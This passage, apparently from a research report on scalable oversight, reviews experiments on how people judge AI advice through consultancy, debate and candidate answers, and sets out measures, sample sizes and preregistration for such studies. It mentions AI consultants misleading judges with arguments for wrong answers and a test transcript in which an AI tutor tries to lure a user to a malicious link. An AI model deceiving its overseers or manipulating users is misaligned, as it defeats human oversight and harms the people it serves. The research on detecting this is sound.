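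Poor suggestions may be one reason. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The result is therefore a poor guide to what better research advice could do.

Effort may have mattered as well. The first 67 participants received a flat fee per question, and the suggestions lowered their accuracy from 74% to 72% (p = 0.027). The other 39 also earned $15 for most of the questions they got right, and the suggestions made no significant difference to their accuracy. But the instructions changed along with the pay, and the second group was small.

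More worryingly, after 20 minutes of online research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right. One participant whose confidence in a wrong answer had grown explained that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. This is plausible, and the $15 bonus didn't prevent the effect. However, all 106 participants saw GPT-4's answer before they started their research. The questions GPT-4 gets wrong may also be ones on which a short web search misleads people, in which case participants would have moved towards the wrong answer without any AI. Experimenters could test this by showing some people the opposite answer,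 or by showing GPT-4's answer only after the research.

A separate group of ten people did the research with no AI and got 73% right, about the same as everyone else. The researchers hadn't assigned these ten at random, and with so few people the true difference could easily be 8 points in either direction. Two of the ten beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied less than half as much in the control group, as they would if many people were relying on the same AI.

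### Debate and consultancy

In open consultancy, an AI chooses which answer to defend, as GPT-4 did in the study by Recchia and colleagues. An overseer who always accepts the AI's answer will be right as often as the AI is, so open consultancy is a hard baseline to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which another method had beaten it.

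Most debate experiments use an easier baseline, ordinary consultancy, in which one expert or AI argues for an answer that the experimenters assign. About half of the assigned answers are wrong, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores only about 50%. In a debate, two experts or AIs argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments before the judge decides.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate and consultancy with human judges, who answered questions about stories that only the experts could read in full. When the experts were people, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy (p = 0.04). Consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

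When the experts were AI models, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges got 78% right after debates and 80% after consultancies, not a significant difference. The researchers attribute this partly to the AI models' poor arguments for wrong answers. If an AI is bad at deceiving judges, consultancy looks safer than it is, so debate's measured advantage depends on how well the experimenters can produce deceptive advice.

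Two later experiments with human judges and AI experts did find an advantage for debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Most mistakes in debates happened because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, usually by picking weak quotations. In consultancies, the most common reason was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. Both findings suggest that the mistakes depended on what information reached the judge, but they come from reading transcripts, not from a further randomized comparison.

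*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy. Consultancy tended to raise people's confidence whether they were right or wrong.

Experts or AI models address the judges in both arrangements, so the novelty of the help and the belief in being helped are unlikely to explain these gaps. Deference is a more serious problem, because it greatly reduces judges' accuracy in consultancy, whereas a debate has no single voice to defer to. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) repeats an earlier objection that the comparison may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half of the time. The comparison also doesn't test whether the judges would have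 done as well with a checklist.

### Taking the rebuttals out

Debate also differs from consultancy in giving each side the chance to answer the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, describe a baseline that removes only this feature. In double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither consultant has seen the other's arguments. The advantage of debate then splits in two:

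debate − consultancy = (debate − double consultancy) + (double consultancy − consultancy)

The first bracket is the value of rebuttal, and the second is the value of hearing both sides. The judges scored 84% after debates and 74% after consultancies. If they had scored 80% after double consultancies, rebuttal would account for 4 of the 10 points and hearing both sides for the other 6.

Two of the experiments with people come close to double consultancy. Recchia and colleagues' arguments for both answers contained no replies, and neither did the one-turn debate in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study. Neither format made people significantly more accurate overall than the control group, who used a chatbot in one experiment and worked alone in the other. Neither experiment included a version with rebuttals, so they can't show how much rebuttals help human judges.

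The other results come from language models acting as judges, so they are evidence only about the information in a transcript. Recchia and colleagues report that double consultancy was the strongest baseline Arnesen and colleagues tried. This suggests hearing both sides accounts for a good part of debate's advantage, at least when the judge is a model.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports conflicting results from newer, preliminary runs on programming problems, in which two consultants worked independently. Adding a second consultant made no detectable difference to the quality of the verdicts when the judge was a larger model, and made them significantly worse when the judge was a smaller one. However, each consultant defended its own solution, and the judge marked each solution separately rather than choosing between two opposing cases, so the two tests of double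 consultancy measure somewhat different things.

Recchia and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kenton and colleagues that used weak models as judges and let the AI pick the answer it would defend. Adding an opponent didn't consistently improve overall accuracy. It raised accuracy when the AI had picked the wrong answer and lowered it when the AI had picked the right one. The human participants who read arguments for both answers showed the same gain when the AI was wrong, without the loss when it was right.

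### Does the method reward an honest AI?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. In one of their examples, the judge believes whatever an AI says. This judge will be very accurate without providing any oversight, because current models usually argue for the right answer when they can choose.

They propose the agent score difference instead, which asks how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Experimenters run the method twice on each question, with the AI arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one:

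agent score difference = log p(right) − log p(wrong)

Here p(right) is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(wrong) is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after the AI has argued for that one. The two needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A judge who trusts the AI completely gives 1 both times and scores 0, so the measure doesn't reward deference to an AI that is usually right.

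The logarithm becomes infinite if a judge assigns an answer zero probability, so the experiment used a version without it. The published formula for this version is 2 × (p(right) − p(wrong)). Half of that value is the difference between how much the judge believes an AI arguing for the right answer and how much it believes one arguing for the wrong answer. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, which chose between a correct solution and a plausible but wrong one for each of 100 school maths problems.

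| What the model judge gets | Gap in belief |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 62 points |
| One argument for one answer | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate, four versions | 68 to 71 points |

For the judge with no help, the gap is its confidence in the right answer minus its confidence in the wrong one. Debate increased this gap by 6 to 9 points, a modest gain in an experiment that the researchers call small and demonstrative. Consultancy had a larger, harmful effect. Reading a single argument did little damage, but the judge was much easier to mislead when it could question the consultant.

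The measure would not have changed the ranking in the experiments with human judges. When the AI argues for the right and wrong answers equally often, the gap between truth and falsehood rises and falls with the average probability the judge gives to the right answer, which is a measure of accuracy. The measure matters more when the AI chooses its own answer, as it did for Bowman and colleagues' participants. It still can't separate the effects of engagement and content, because an assistant that only made people read more carefully could also widen the gap.

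### Two candidate answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Jain's later project, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to a question, each with a short explanation, much like Shi and colleagues' candidate answers. The comparison used 122 of the questions on which the model was least confident. They ranged from science and reading comprehension to whether an AI in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

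People with the two candidates got 38.3% right, compared with 28.4% for people without them and 37.7% for the model. The table separates the questions by whether the model's own answer was right.

| | Without the candidates | With the candidates | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (6 to 29) |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (−2 to 13) |

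Only the gain on the first row is statistically significant. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that people relied too much on the AI, and add that participants adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong. That rate is high, but participants did no worse on those questions than people without the suggestions. Any assistant with useful information should help more where it is right. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain, since a rough calculation puts it at 12 points with a margin of error of about 14.

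An engagement effect should appear even where the model is wrong, so it might account for some of the 5.3 points. But the second candidate was sometimes right when the first was wrong, which would also raise the score, while persuasive wrong answers would lower it. Separating these influences would require a group that gets two uninformative suggestions.

The comparison group is also unusual. It was a separate, much larger sample, and the researchers let everyone use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. The experiment therefore compares people who saw GPT-5-mini's suggestions with people who used tools they chose themselves. Some of the comparison group had AI help too, so people's belief that they were being helped is a less likely explanation for the gap, but differences between the two samples could account for part of it.

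Xu and colleagues also tested a method in which people completed subtasks and the model combined their responses into a final answer. It shows how help can keep people busy without letting them oversee anything. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The model divided the problem into subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, none of which addressed whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. By majority vote, the method gave the wrong answer on all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour.

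### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study goes furthest in isolating a single component of the advice. The researchers split online raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the AI assistant but could search the web, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

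Unaided raters got 69.3% of their judgements right. Those who saw the AI's search results and the quotations it selected got 73.3% right (p = 0.023). No other version of the assistance produced a significant gain, whether it showed verdicts, confidence scores, reasoning or a debate. With nine versions tested, one p-value of 0.023 is not strong evidence by itself.

The comparisons between assisted groups are more informative. Raters who saw evidence did better than those who saw the verdict and confidence score (p = 0.043) and those who read the debate (p = 0.003). All three groups had an AI panel with similar warnings that it could mislead them, so the panel's novelty and the raters' belief that they were being helped probably don't explain the differences. Copying is also unlikely to explain the evidence group's gain, since that group saw no verdict, although the choice of quotations may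 have hinted at one.

The versions that showed more of the AI's opinion failed because their benefits and harms roughly cancelled out. When the AI was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, who were 61.5% accurate. Raters who saw only the evidence were 79.3% accurate when the AI was right and 64.0% accurate when it was wrong.

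Neither this study nor those by Bowman, Recchia, Xu and their colleagues included a placebo assistant or one that the researchers had deliberately made worse. The closest to a placebo was Jain and colleagues' group that saw only the AI's searches and their results, without the selected quotations. These raters had a panel to read and an AI that appeared to be helping them, yet they did about as well as people with no assistant, whether the AI was right or wrong. This suggests that having a panel to read is not enough to raise accuracy.

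This makes a large engagement effect on this task less likely, but it's not a clean test. Search results carry some information, and the researchers suspect that raters may have ignored them. With about 72 people in the group, the study could also have failed to detect a gain of a few points. Unaided raters were already researching each sentence online, so the panel was less likely to make them look again than it would be with overseers who answer from memory.

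The study's best-known figure comes from combining human and AI verdicts. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident and used a majority vote of human raters elsewhere. Over all 1,918 sentences, this method was 89.3% accurate with unaided raters and 91.3% accurate with raters who had the evidence, while the AI alone was 87.7% accurate. But the unaided ratings came from an earlier round, and many of the raters with evidence had practised in between. In a later round, the same method reached 90.3% with unaided raters, so practice may account for part of the 2-point improvement.

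In that later round, aided and unaided raters worked at the same time, with about 470 people in each group. Showing evidence no longer raised accuracy on the uncertain sentences (p = 0.647), and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy (p = 0.004). By then, unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The raters had probably learned to find much of what the assistant used to find for them, although some of the original 4-point gain may have been chance.

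## Choosing items, scores and sample sizes

Overall accuracy did not show either the benefit or the harm of the fullest version of Jain and colleagues' assistant. On other tasks, overall accuracy can make copying an assistant's answers look like good judgement.

### Accuracy where the AI is right and where it is wrong

Suppose an assistant gives the right verdict on 80 sentences out of 100. Some overseers mostly copy its verdicts. Others ignore the verdicts but think harder because the assistant is there. A third group checks the assistant's reasons and can often tell when it is wrong. The table compares these three groups with people working alone and with a company that accepts every verdict unread.

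| | AI right (80 sentences) | AI wrong (20 sentences) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly copying | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Extra thought | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Telling good advice from bad | 85% | 65% | 81% |
| Accepting every verdict | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Overseers who copy the assistant score 10 points higher on overall accuracy than those who think harder, but they catch only 4 of its 20 mistakes, while those who think harder catch about 13. The bottom row shows that the company could have reached 80% without any overseers, which makes a rise from 60% to 76% look less impressive. Only the overseers who check the assistant's reasons exceed 80%, by one point.

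The unaided group needs the same split, because the questions an AI gets wrong are often ones people get wrong too, as in the study by Xu and colleagues.

Splitting the scores reveals deference, but it doesn't separate the effect of engagement from the effect of content. An equal gain on both kinds of sentence could come from extra thought or from true evidence the assistant gave alongside a wrong verdict. Experimenters still need a placebo group to distinguish these two causes.

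*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise in accuracy that came almost entirely from people agreeing with the AI more often. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right about 75% of the cars. People who saw only the AI's verdict were 61.8% accurate. Those who also saw explanations and two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one based on the technical details, were 66.9% accurate. They accepted more of the AI's right verdicts (77.4% against 67.8%) but also more of its wrong ones (64.6% against 56.2%). Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the AI helped.

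Teams of people and AI systems can outperform the AI alone, though. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), such teams answered 81.7% of questions correctly. The best AI on each team, picked with hindsight, would have answered about three quarters correctly, and the people alone just over a third.

Even when no single answer is right, experimenters can estimate how people would score if they blindly accepted the AI's advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) took decisions that clinicians had made without the AI and scored those that happened to match its advice.

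### Separating good judgement from a readiness to object

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, replaces accuracy with two scores. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well an overseer tells errors from correct work. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence she needs before she objects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. H is the share of errors they correct, and F is the share of true statements they wrongly change:

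d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive c means that the overseer is reluctant to object, and a negative one means that she objects readily. Applied to the assistant's verdicts in the invented example, the formulas give these scores:

| | Wrong verdicts rejected (H) | Right verdicts rejected (F) | d′ | c |
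|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Mostly copying | 20% | 10% | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| Extra thought | 66% | 34% | 0.82 | 0 |
| Telling good advice from bad | 65% | 15% | 1.42 | 0.33 |

Overseers without an assistant never see its verdicts, so for them "rejected" means that their own answer differs from the verdict. Copying raised accuracy by 16 points, but sensitivity fell slightly. In the used-car experiment, showing people everything instead of only the verdict mainly made them less willing to object. The published rates imply that sensitivity rose from 0.31 to 0.38, while the criterion rose from 0.31 to 0.56.

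Anyone who catches all five errors on a short test has an H of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds half an error to the number caught and one to the total number of errors, giving 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. With so few errors, the correction changes the score a lot, so experimenters need to pool several tests.

Overseers can also lean towards accepting or rejecting sentences regardless of the assistant's verdict. With the earlier assistant that only asks "Are you sure?", accuracy rose on a set of mostly inaccurate sentences, but sensitivity to inaccurate sentences fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.51. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI assistance usually miss such shifts because they measure only performance and agreement with the AI.

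Text that adds no evidence can cause a shift like this, at least when the overseers are language models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations while always showing them the relevant reviews. Some recommendations came with a description of the checks that an assistant had supposedly made. The models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations, however long the description was. But as the description grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%. A placebo assistant's text might also shift people's criterion, in either direction, so experimenters should compare c as well as accuracy between the placebo group and the group without help.

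The best threshold for objecting depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do, so a lean towards objecting isn't always a fault. If true statements outnumber errors by four to one, but four times as much is at stake on each error as on each true statement, the two effects cancel and the overseer should lean neither way. If 40 times as much is at stake, she should object on slight suspicion, even though this will lower her overall accuracy.

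### Comparing overseers with an ideal decision-maker

Sensitivity measures how well people judge advice, but not how much better they could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's answer and the AI's, and knows how often each is right in each kind of case. It measures reliance only on items where the two answers differ, because when they match, accepting the AI's answer doesn't show whether the person relied on it.

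Suppose that, out of 100 sentences, an overseer would get 60 right alone, the AI gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 56 sentences, 48 of them correctly, and differ on 44. Suppose also that 30 of those 44 concern general knowledge, where the AI is right on 28, and the other 14 concern the overseer's home town, where she is right on 10. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the 30 and the overseer on the 14, and gets 86 right (48 + 28 + 10).

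An overseer who always follows the AI gets 80 right. She loses 6 points by relying on it too much, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Another overseer follows the AI on 30 of the 44, the ideal number, but picks them at random and gets only about 74 right. His 12 lost points are discrimination loss, because he trusts the AI the right amount but on the wrong sentences. Training him to trust it either more or less would not fix that.

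Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that used questions from the law school admission test. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their opinions. That experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together, and a pilot study could have revealed this in advance.

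The ideal score is hard to estimate when every item is a different text, because an analyst with hindsight can assume the ideal decision-maker knows every answer. Guo and colleagues use the score under that assumption as an upper limit and group similar items to get a lower limit.

Their method also needs each person's own answer before the advice appears, so everyone considers the item twice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to estimate reliance without a first answer. If 40% of the control group disagrees with the AI on an item and 10% of the assisted group does, the assistant has persuaded about three quarters of those who would have disagreed. The paper scores an item as zero if people moved away from the AI's answer. In small groups this could inflate the average, because it counts chance movements towards the AI's answer but not away from it.

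The same approach can measure the value of the advice itself. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the value of a piece of information as the ideal decision-maker's expected score with it minus the expected score without it. If half of the sentences are accurate, guessing gets 50 out of 100 right and following the AI's verdict gets 80, so the verdict is worth 30 points. It is worth only 20 points to someone who already has the overseer's answers, which get 60 right. A placebo assistant's text should be worth zero points.

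In data from an experiment on detecting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value by this measure, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. Judgements people made with the AI's predictions in front of them contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone.

Two assistants can also be equally accurate but differ in how much they add to what people know. In Guo and colleagues' own experiment, 421 people each guessed the prices of 12 houses, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's estimate. Both versions of the AI missed by about 14% on average, but one used two details whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants. People's errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with that version and 6.0 with the other. When an explanation highlighted where the AI had something to add, the reductions were 6.9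 and 5.3 points.

This design isolates content well because the two assistants looked the same and were equally reliable. Part of the roughly 6-point drop could still come from having a second try.

### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment has 80% power if it would detect a true effect of the expected size four times out of five. For two groups with accuracies p₁ and p₂, tested at the usual 5% level, the number of independent judgements each group needs is approximately

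n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling 70% from 60% takes about 353 judgements per group. Because the gap is squared, telling 70% from 66% takes about 2,130.

Twenty judgements from one overseer provide less information than one judgement from each of 20 overseers, because a skilled overseer tends to do well on all 20. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. That correlation corresponds to overseers whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The table applies this formula to the running example.

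| Comparison | Accuracy | Independent judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help and good assistant | 60% and 70% | 353 | 35 |
| No help and placebo | 60% and 66% | 1,010 | 99 |
| Placebo and good assistant | 66% and 70% | 2,130 | 208 |
| Second look and placebo | 64% and 66% | 8,920 | 870 |

Testing the content of the advice therefore takes about six times as many people as showing that the whole package works. The number also depends on the correlation, since comparing the placebo with the good assistant takes about 511 people per group at a correlation of 0.2 and 107 at zero. Mishra and colleagues found almost no differences in skill between their participants, but overseers who range from novices to specialists would differ far more.

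More judgements per person help up to a point. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020) emphasise this in *Power Contours*, where they ask experimenters to plan the number of people and the number of judgements per person together. At a correlation of 0.05, 127 people per group would be enough if each made 100 judgements instead of 20. But each group would still need at least 107 people however many judgements each person made, and overseers would tire, making their later judgements less useful.

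Splitting the results by whether the AI was right raises the required sample size again. If the assistant is wrong on one sentence in five, each person judges only 4 such sentences out of 20. Detecting a 10-point difference on those sentences takes about 102 people per group instead of 35. Experimenters could make the assistant wrong on half of the sentences, which cuts the number to about 52, and then weight the scores for right and wrong advice by how often each occurs in practice. However, overseers may stop trusting an assistant that is wrong so often, and the results would then describe a different situation.

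Simulated participants are a poor guide to sample size. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared real experiments with versions in which language models played the participants. When the models had read interviews with real people, the effects they produced implied that a study would need 3 to 20 people per group, whereas the effects in the real participants implied 21 to 145, excluding one study with an effect close to zero.

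Experimenters also have to allow for exclusions, which can differ between groups. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used simulations to set a target of 85 people in each of four groups. The researchers excluded 38, 19 and 9 people from the three groups with AI support, and substantially more from the group without it. They assigned the first 400 participants at random and the other 151 non-randomly, to whichever groups were short.

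### Sampling items as well as people

Those calculations show only whether new overseers would get similar results on the same 20 sentences, but a company wants to know about sentences that nobody has judged yet. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) warn in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that analyses that ignore variation between items report far too many false effects.

If everyone judges the same items, differences in difficulty cancel out between groups. Differences in how much the assistant helps do not. If its effect varies across q items with a standard deviation of s, the squared standard error of the average effect contains a term

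s² ÷ q

that no number of overseers can reduce. A standard deviation of 20 points is not extreme. Copying an assistant that is right on 80% of sentences gains 30 points on those and loses 40 on the rest, a standard deviation of 28.

If s is 20 points and the experiment uses only 20 sentences, it would have less than 60% power to detect a 10-point effect and about 14% power to detect a 4-point effect, however many overseers take part. Detecting a 4-point effect would take about 200 sentences. Judd and colleagues cite a field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

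Each overseer can judge 20 sentences from a pool of several hundred rather than all of them, which gives more statistical power for the same effort. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected 14,789 judgements from 1,277 people on whether texts from a pool of 678 were written by an AI.

The statistical model has to let the assistant's effect vary between items. The models in that study and in Mishra and colleagues' let difficulty vary from item to item, but let the effect of the help vary only between a few broad types of item. Variation within those types limits how far the results apply to new items. Because the models leave it out, the estimates may be less certain than they look.

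Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, thinks researchers worry too much about sampling large numbers of items. He argues that five to ten carefully chosen items are often enough, because what matters is that each produces an effect for the hypothesised reason. This approach suits an experiment on mechanism, such as whether overseers use a particular fact when it appears, but a claim about how much an assistant will help at work needs a broad sample of that work.

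His other recommendation, to plot the effect for every item, is useful in both cases. He reanalysed a study in which people were more willing to reveal someone's secret if the person had acted on purpose. Nearly half of the 20 scenarios showed no effect. The largest effect came from a scenario about a man who had cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables, and people may have wanted to get him help. Some spread between items is due to chance, so the plot also has to show how much spread to expect from chance alone. If every sentence had the same true effect of 10 points, with 30 judgements per group on each, the observed effects would range from about −14 to +34.

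### Scores that one answer can dominate

On a true-or-false test with 20 items, one item can change the average by at most 5 points. A score based on distance from the true number has no such limit, so one badly understood item can decide the result, as the bitcoin hash rate did in the forecasting experiment. For quantities that vary enormously, experimenters can score the logarithm of the ratio between the answer and the truth, so that answers ten times too high and ten times too low count equally. They should set any cap on extreme scores before the experiment, and afterwards recalculate the result with each item left out in turn.

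Overseers give more information by reporting a probability than by answering yes or no, if the score rewards honesty. Suppose someone is 70% sure that a sentence is accurate. If the score is the distance between her answer and the truth, her expected error is 0.42 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%, so she can lower her expected error by exaggerating. The Brier score squares the distance, so her expected error is 0.21 for the honest answer and 0.30 for the exaggeration.

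Overseers also need to know how the experimenters will score them. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers can't call decisions worse or biased if participants weren't given enough information to know what a good decision was. For example, an overseer who rejects every doubtful sentence isn't making a mistake if she thinks a missed error is worse than a false alarm.

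### When finding no difference means something

Suppose a company chooses its sample size to detect the total effect, with 35 people per group, and then compares the good assistant with the placebo. If the true difference is 4 points, the experiment has about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. A typical result would be a difference of 4 points with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 11, so the advice could be contributing nothing or could account for the assistant's entire 10-point benefit.

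Experimenters need an equivalence test to show that two assistants are practically equal. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference they consider unimportant, which sets limits on either side of zero. They then test separately whether the true difference is below the upper limit and above the lower one. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits. If the margin is 3 points, an interval from −1 to 2 shows equivalence, while one from −2 to 5 is inconclusive. A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter, for example with an interval from 0.5 to 2.5.

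These tests need large samples. Suppose both groups have a true score of 66%, each person makes 20 judgements, and the correlation between judgements by the same person is 0.05. Showing that the groups are within 3 points of each other then takes about 417 people per group, and showing that they are within 2 points takes about 937 per group.

A wide margin makes the test easier to pass but can make the result meaningless. In a large experiment with a margin of 5 points, the good assistant would count as equivalent to the placebo even though the advice supplies 4 of the 10 points. The FDA requires the margin in a drug trial to be no larger than the smallest benefit the established drug reliably has over a placebo. Its European counterpart, the EMA, says no single rule fits every situation. For an assistant, a sensible margin is the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify paying for better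 advice.

Even a narrow interval around zero can mislead if the experiment could not have detected a difference. If overseers click at random, every group scores about 50%, and a large enough sample will make all the assistants appear equivalent. Drug researchers use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. The FDA points out that two drugs will look equally good if neither worked in the trial. In conditions such as depression and anxiety, where many patients improve on a placebo, effective drugs often fail to beat it even in well-run trials.

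Researchers can check whether an experiment on overseers can detect a difference by including a comparison that should produce one. One group could get an assistant that always shows the fact that settles the question. If that group does no better than the placebo group, either the overseers weren't reading or the sentences were too easy or too hard for advice to matter. A tie between the other assistants would then be weak evidence that they are equally helpful.

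The forecasting experiment had no such comparison. Its capable assistants beat the control model, but the models differed in too many ways for this result to prove that the experiment could detect a difference in advice quality alone.

### What to preregister and report

Before the experiment, the researchers should preregister:

- the main comparison, and the smallest difference that would matter
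- how they will draw the items, how many there will be, and how often the assistant will be right
- the scoring rule, any caps, and what participants will be told about both
- the sample size, with the assumed correlation within people and variation between items
- exclusion rules that use only information from before assignment
- any equivalence margin, the reason for it, and the comparison that will demonstrate assay sensitivity

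Afterwards, they should report:

- each group's accuracy where the AI was right and where it was wrong, beside the accuracy of accepting every verdict
- sensitivity and criterion for each group
- a confidence interval for every difference, from a model that lets both people and items vary
- the effect on each item, and the main result with each item left out
- the number of people excluded from each group, and why
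- the advice that participants received, with the results of the manipulation check
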